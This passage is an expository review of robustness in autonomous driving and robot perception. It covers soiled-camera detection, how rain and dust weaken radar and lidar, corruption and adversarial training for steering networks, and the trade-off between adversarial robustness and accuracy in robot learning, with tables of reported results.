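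A car can often clean a dirty sensor instead of relying on a model trained to handle dirt. *SoilingNet*, by Uřičář and colleagues, describes a system in which a network detects soiling and triggers a spray of warm water. Some systems then blow off the remaining water with air. False alarms are a practical problem because they waste water from a small tank that needs regular refilling.

The detector divided each picture into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. It found about 99% or more of the soiled tiles on all four cameras, but only 59% of the tiles it marked as soiled on the front camera were actually soiled. Motion blur at high speed often confused it because the blur looks like transparent soiling. A network trained on the front and rear cameras also did worse on the side cameras, so distribution shift is a problem for dirt detectors too.

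In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář and colleagues raised a detector's score on real soiling from 74% to 92% by adding 8,000 artificially soiled pictures to a training set of 8,000 real ones. Training on the artificial pictures alone gave only 47%. The artificial mud therefore differs from real mud in ways that affect the detector, which is a reason for caution about robustness tests that use only artificial mud.

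If the camera can't be cleaned, the car can rely on it less. The simplest response is to switch off everything that depends on the camera, but if a detector locates the dirt, the car can ignore only the affected region. Ignoring a region works well for older algorithms that process each part of a picture separately. In a deep network, mud in one corner can affect the output elsewhere, and *SoilingNet* notes that nobody had yet studied this effect. Another option is to restore the picture before recognition, which suits transparent soiling because part of the scene remains visible.

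Other sensors can fill some of the gaps. According to figures from Zhang and colleagues, heavy rain weakens a common type of car radar by about 10 decibels per kilometre, compared with about 35 for lidar in similarly poor visibility. Over 100 metres, the radar signal keeps 79% of its power and the lidar signal 45%. However, radar has low resolution and is poor at recognising pedestrians and the shapes of objects. Ultrasonic sensors also work in poor visibility, but their range is normally no more than 11 metres.

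The backup sensors also get dirty. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which a layer of dust reduced a laser scanner's maximum range by 75%, and others in which water drops on the scanner's window weakened the signal by 25% to 50%. Sometimes the safest choice is to stop driving, and a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan stopped operating whenever rain or snow was heavy enough to keep its windscreen wipers running continuously.

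### Steering from disturbed pictures

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, trained networks to choose a steering angle from a single picture of the road. Their adversary was limited to nine realistic disturbances: blur, noise, lens distortion, and lightening or darkening any of six colour channels.

In each round of training, they tested the current network on every disturbance at several strengths and picked the strength that hurt performance most. They then trained on the nine chosen sets and the original pictures. A final stage used only clean pictures and stopped if overall accuracy began to fall. Because this procedure only compares scores, it also works for disturbances such as lens distortion, where computing a gradient is difficult.

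The tests measured mean accuracy, which is the share of predicted steering angles within a given error limit, averaged over six limits from 1.5 to 75 degrees. This measure is lenient because a prediction that is 10 degrees off still counts as correct under three of the six limits.

The table shows the average gain in points over ordinary training on SullyChen, a public set of driving pictures. The new disturbances were motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog.

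| Training | Clean | Nine known disturbances | Combinations of them | Seven new disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disturbed pictures | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial changes to internal features | −0.7 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Worst strength of each disturbance | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Worst strength, with a frequency branch | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

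On new disturbances, choosing the worst strengths gained only about one point more than training on all the disturbed pictures. Adding a frequency branch to the network, which processes the picture's Fourier transform, gained almost five more. Most of the full method's advantage in new conditions came from this change to the network rather than from the search for harmful disturbances. The search looks more useful on combinations of disturbances, where the gap was almost six points, but the final stage of clean training may account for part of that gap.

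The method that perturbs internal features is closer to standard adversarial training. It gained 8.2 points on new disturbances in the earlier study, but only 0.6 points when Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) tested it in *AutoJoin* with the same network design and driving pictures. Its accuracy on clean pictures also fell by 6.7 points. On a different set of driving pictures, A2D2, the gain on new disturbances was 11.2 points, so transfer seems to depend heavily on the data and the details of training.

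AutoJoin itself uses random disturbances, drawing the strength for each picture from a range that starts at zero and widens as training succeeds. The network also learns to reconstruct the clean picture, which is meant to give the steering part cleaner features. On SullyChen, AutoJoin reached 81.9% on new disturbances, compared with 78.5% for Shen and colleagues' method and 67.4% for ordinary training. On combinations of disturbances, the figures were 64.7%, 53.7% and 38.5% respectively.

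Villarreal and colleagues call this adversarial training, although AutoJoin never searches for the worst disturbance. The reconstruction task may explain some of its lead over Shen and colleagues' method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using random rather than worst-case disturbances. Still, it shows that a method can do very well on the main task without such a search. Each pass through the training data also took 83% less time.

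All these steering scores come from recorded pictures. In a moving car, a small steering error changes the next picture, and the errors can build up until the car leaves the road.

### A robot that follows people

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested two networks on a physical four-wheeled robot. A person switches the robot on with one gesture and off with another, and while it is on, it follows them at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises the gestures in camera pictures, and the other turns lidar measurements into motor commands.

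For the gesture network, the researchers fine-tuned the last few layers of a ResNet-50 on 1,825 pictures, using the fast gradient sign method with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 or 2/255. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios and counted how often it switched on or off without a command.

| Training radius | Accuracy on clean validation pictures | Wrong switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | 2 |
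| 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 |

Four scenarios involved a surgical mask, direct sunlight or artificial lighting, so they give some idea of robustness to natural changes. Across these four, the ordinary network made no wrong switches, the network trained at 1/255 made one, and the network trained at 2/255 made eight. The counts are small, but they give no sign that adversarial robustness transfers to natural changes.

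Clean accuracy also fell much more than in Kireev and colleagues' experiments on small photographs, where training with a radius of 1/255 lowered it by less than two points. Lechner and colleagues had few pictures and updated only part of the network, which may have made it harder for the network to learn from the attacks.

The researchers trained the lidar network differently because they wanted to guarantee that the robot would never drive forwards with an object less than 20 centimetres in front of it. They defined sets of lidar readings that contain such an object, called safety domains, and penalised the network's worst answer in each set. To do this, they used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network and calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the loss. An attack such as projected gradient descent gives no such guarantee, because it may miss the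 worst case.

| Safety requirement | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Object detected by three neighbouring beams | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Object detected by a single beam | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Single beam, with a wider range of surroundings | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The guarantee was useful because an attacker could make the ordinary network drive forwards with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, but could not do this to the other three. However, the robot became much worse at its job. Safety-domain training covers very different inputs from small perturbations, so the result is more informative about how strict guarantees reduce performance than about whether protection transfers to natural noise.

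Lechner and colleagues also classified the errors by how they were distributed. A transient error is a wrong answer to one input when the network answers all nearby inputs correctly. A conditional error affects a particular group of inputs, and a systematic error affects all inputs. Because the gesture mistakes were spread across the scenarios, the researchers classed them as transient. The lidar failures were conditional. At the two milder safety levels, the robot failed only while driving forwards, in situations close to those where it had been trained not to drive forwards. At both levels, it failed in a narrow hallway and on a route around boxes.

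A robot might avoid isolated mistakes by waiting until several pictures in a row give the same answer, but waiting would not help if the network consistently gets hallways wrong. The paper also gives a proof that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. The proof is less informative than the robot tests because it assumes that the training loss stays at or above the limit set for the safety domains, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

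### Larger networks and better training

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 models to test whether newer techniques could prevent these losses. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, a stronger penalty on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its input. They repeated the gesture and lidar tasks on recorded data, without new runs on the physical robot, and added a simulated driving task.

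The driving task is the most direct test of natural distribution shift. The networks learned to steer from recordings made in summer and winter. Each network then drove 100 simulated runs in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Leaving the road counted as a crash.

Most ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. Among the adversarially trained networks, the larger convolutional network and the vision transformer performed best with a large training radius, but no network could drive safely at the largest radii. Adversarial training made every design worse at night and especially in autumn, both of which were missing from the training data.

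The frequency account predicts that adversarially trained networks will perform poorly when contrast changes, but that alone cannot explain the crashes, because the researchers rescaled every picture to the same average brightness and contrast. They also did not train a network with random noise, so the experiment does not show whether noise augmentation would have done better in autumn or at night.

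The gesture results are less one-sided. This time the researchers fine-tuned every layer. They also collected 459 new test pictures meant to resemble real use of the robot. The table shows average accuracy on these pictures over five training runs.

| Network | Ordinary | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 with weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 76.0% | 68.6% | 51.8% | 41.4% |
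| ViT-Small | 94.1% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 66.6% |
| ViT-Large | 85.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 71.0% | 47.2% | 88.9% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-Small lost accuracy at every radius. ViT-Large, the largest vision transformer tested, gained 4 points at a radius of 1/255. With weight perturbation, it gained 3 points even at 8/255, and its accuracy under attack on the validation pictures rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. The gains on the new pictures may be due to chance, since results for the same settings typically varied by about 3 points between runs. But ViT-Large showed no sign of a trade-off at those settings.

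Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary performance still outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude. That fits the driving results better than the results for ViT-Large. They compare against the best ordinary network, ViT-Small, which was 4 points more accurate than any adversarially trained one. ViT-Small is the better choice if only accuracy on natural pictures matters, but if the robot also has to resist attacks, ViT-Large with weight perturbation adds a great deal of protection and loses about 5 points of accuracy.

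A larger network helped much less on the lidar task. Making the network about sixteen times larger raised validation accuracy from 76.3% to 78.5% with the single-beam safety requirement, but ordinary training improved by almost as much, from 83.2% to 85.2%. The gap stayed at about 7 points, and at about 31 points with the strictest requirement. The physical robot had needed a validation accuracy of roughly 80% to perform acceptably, and none of the networks with a safety guarantee reached that level.
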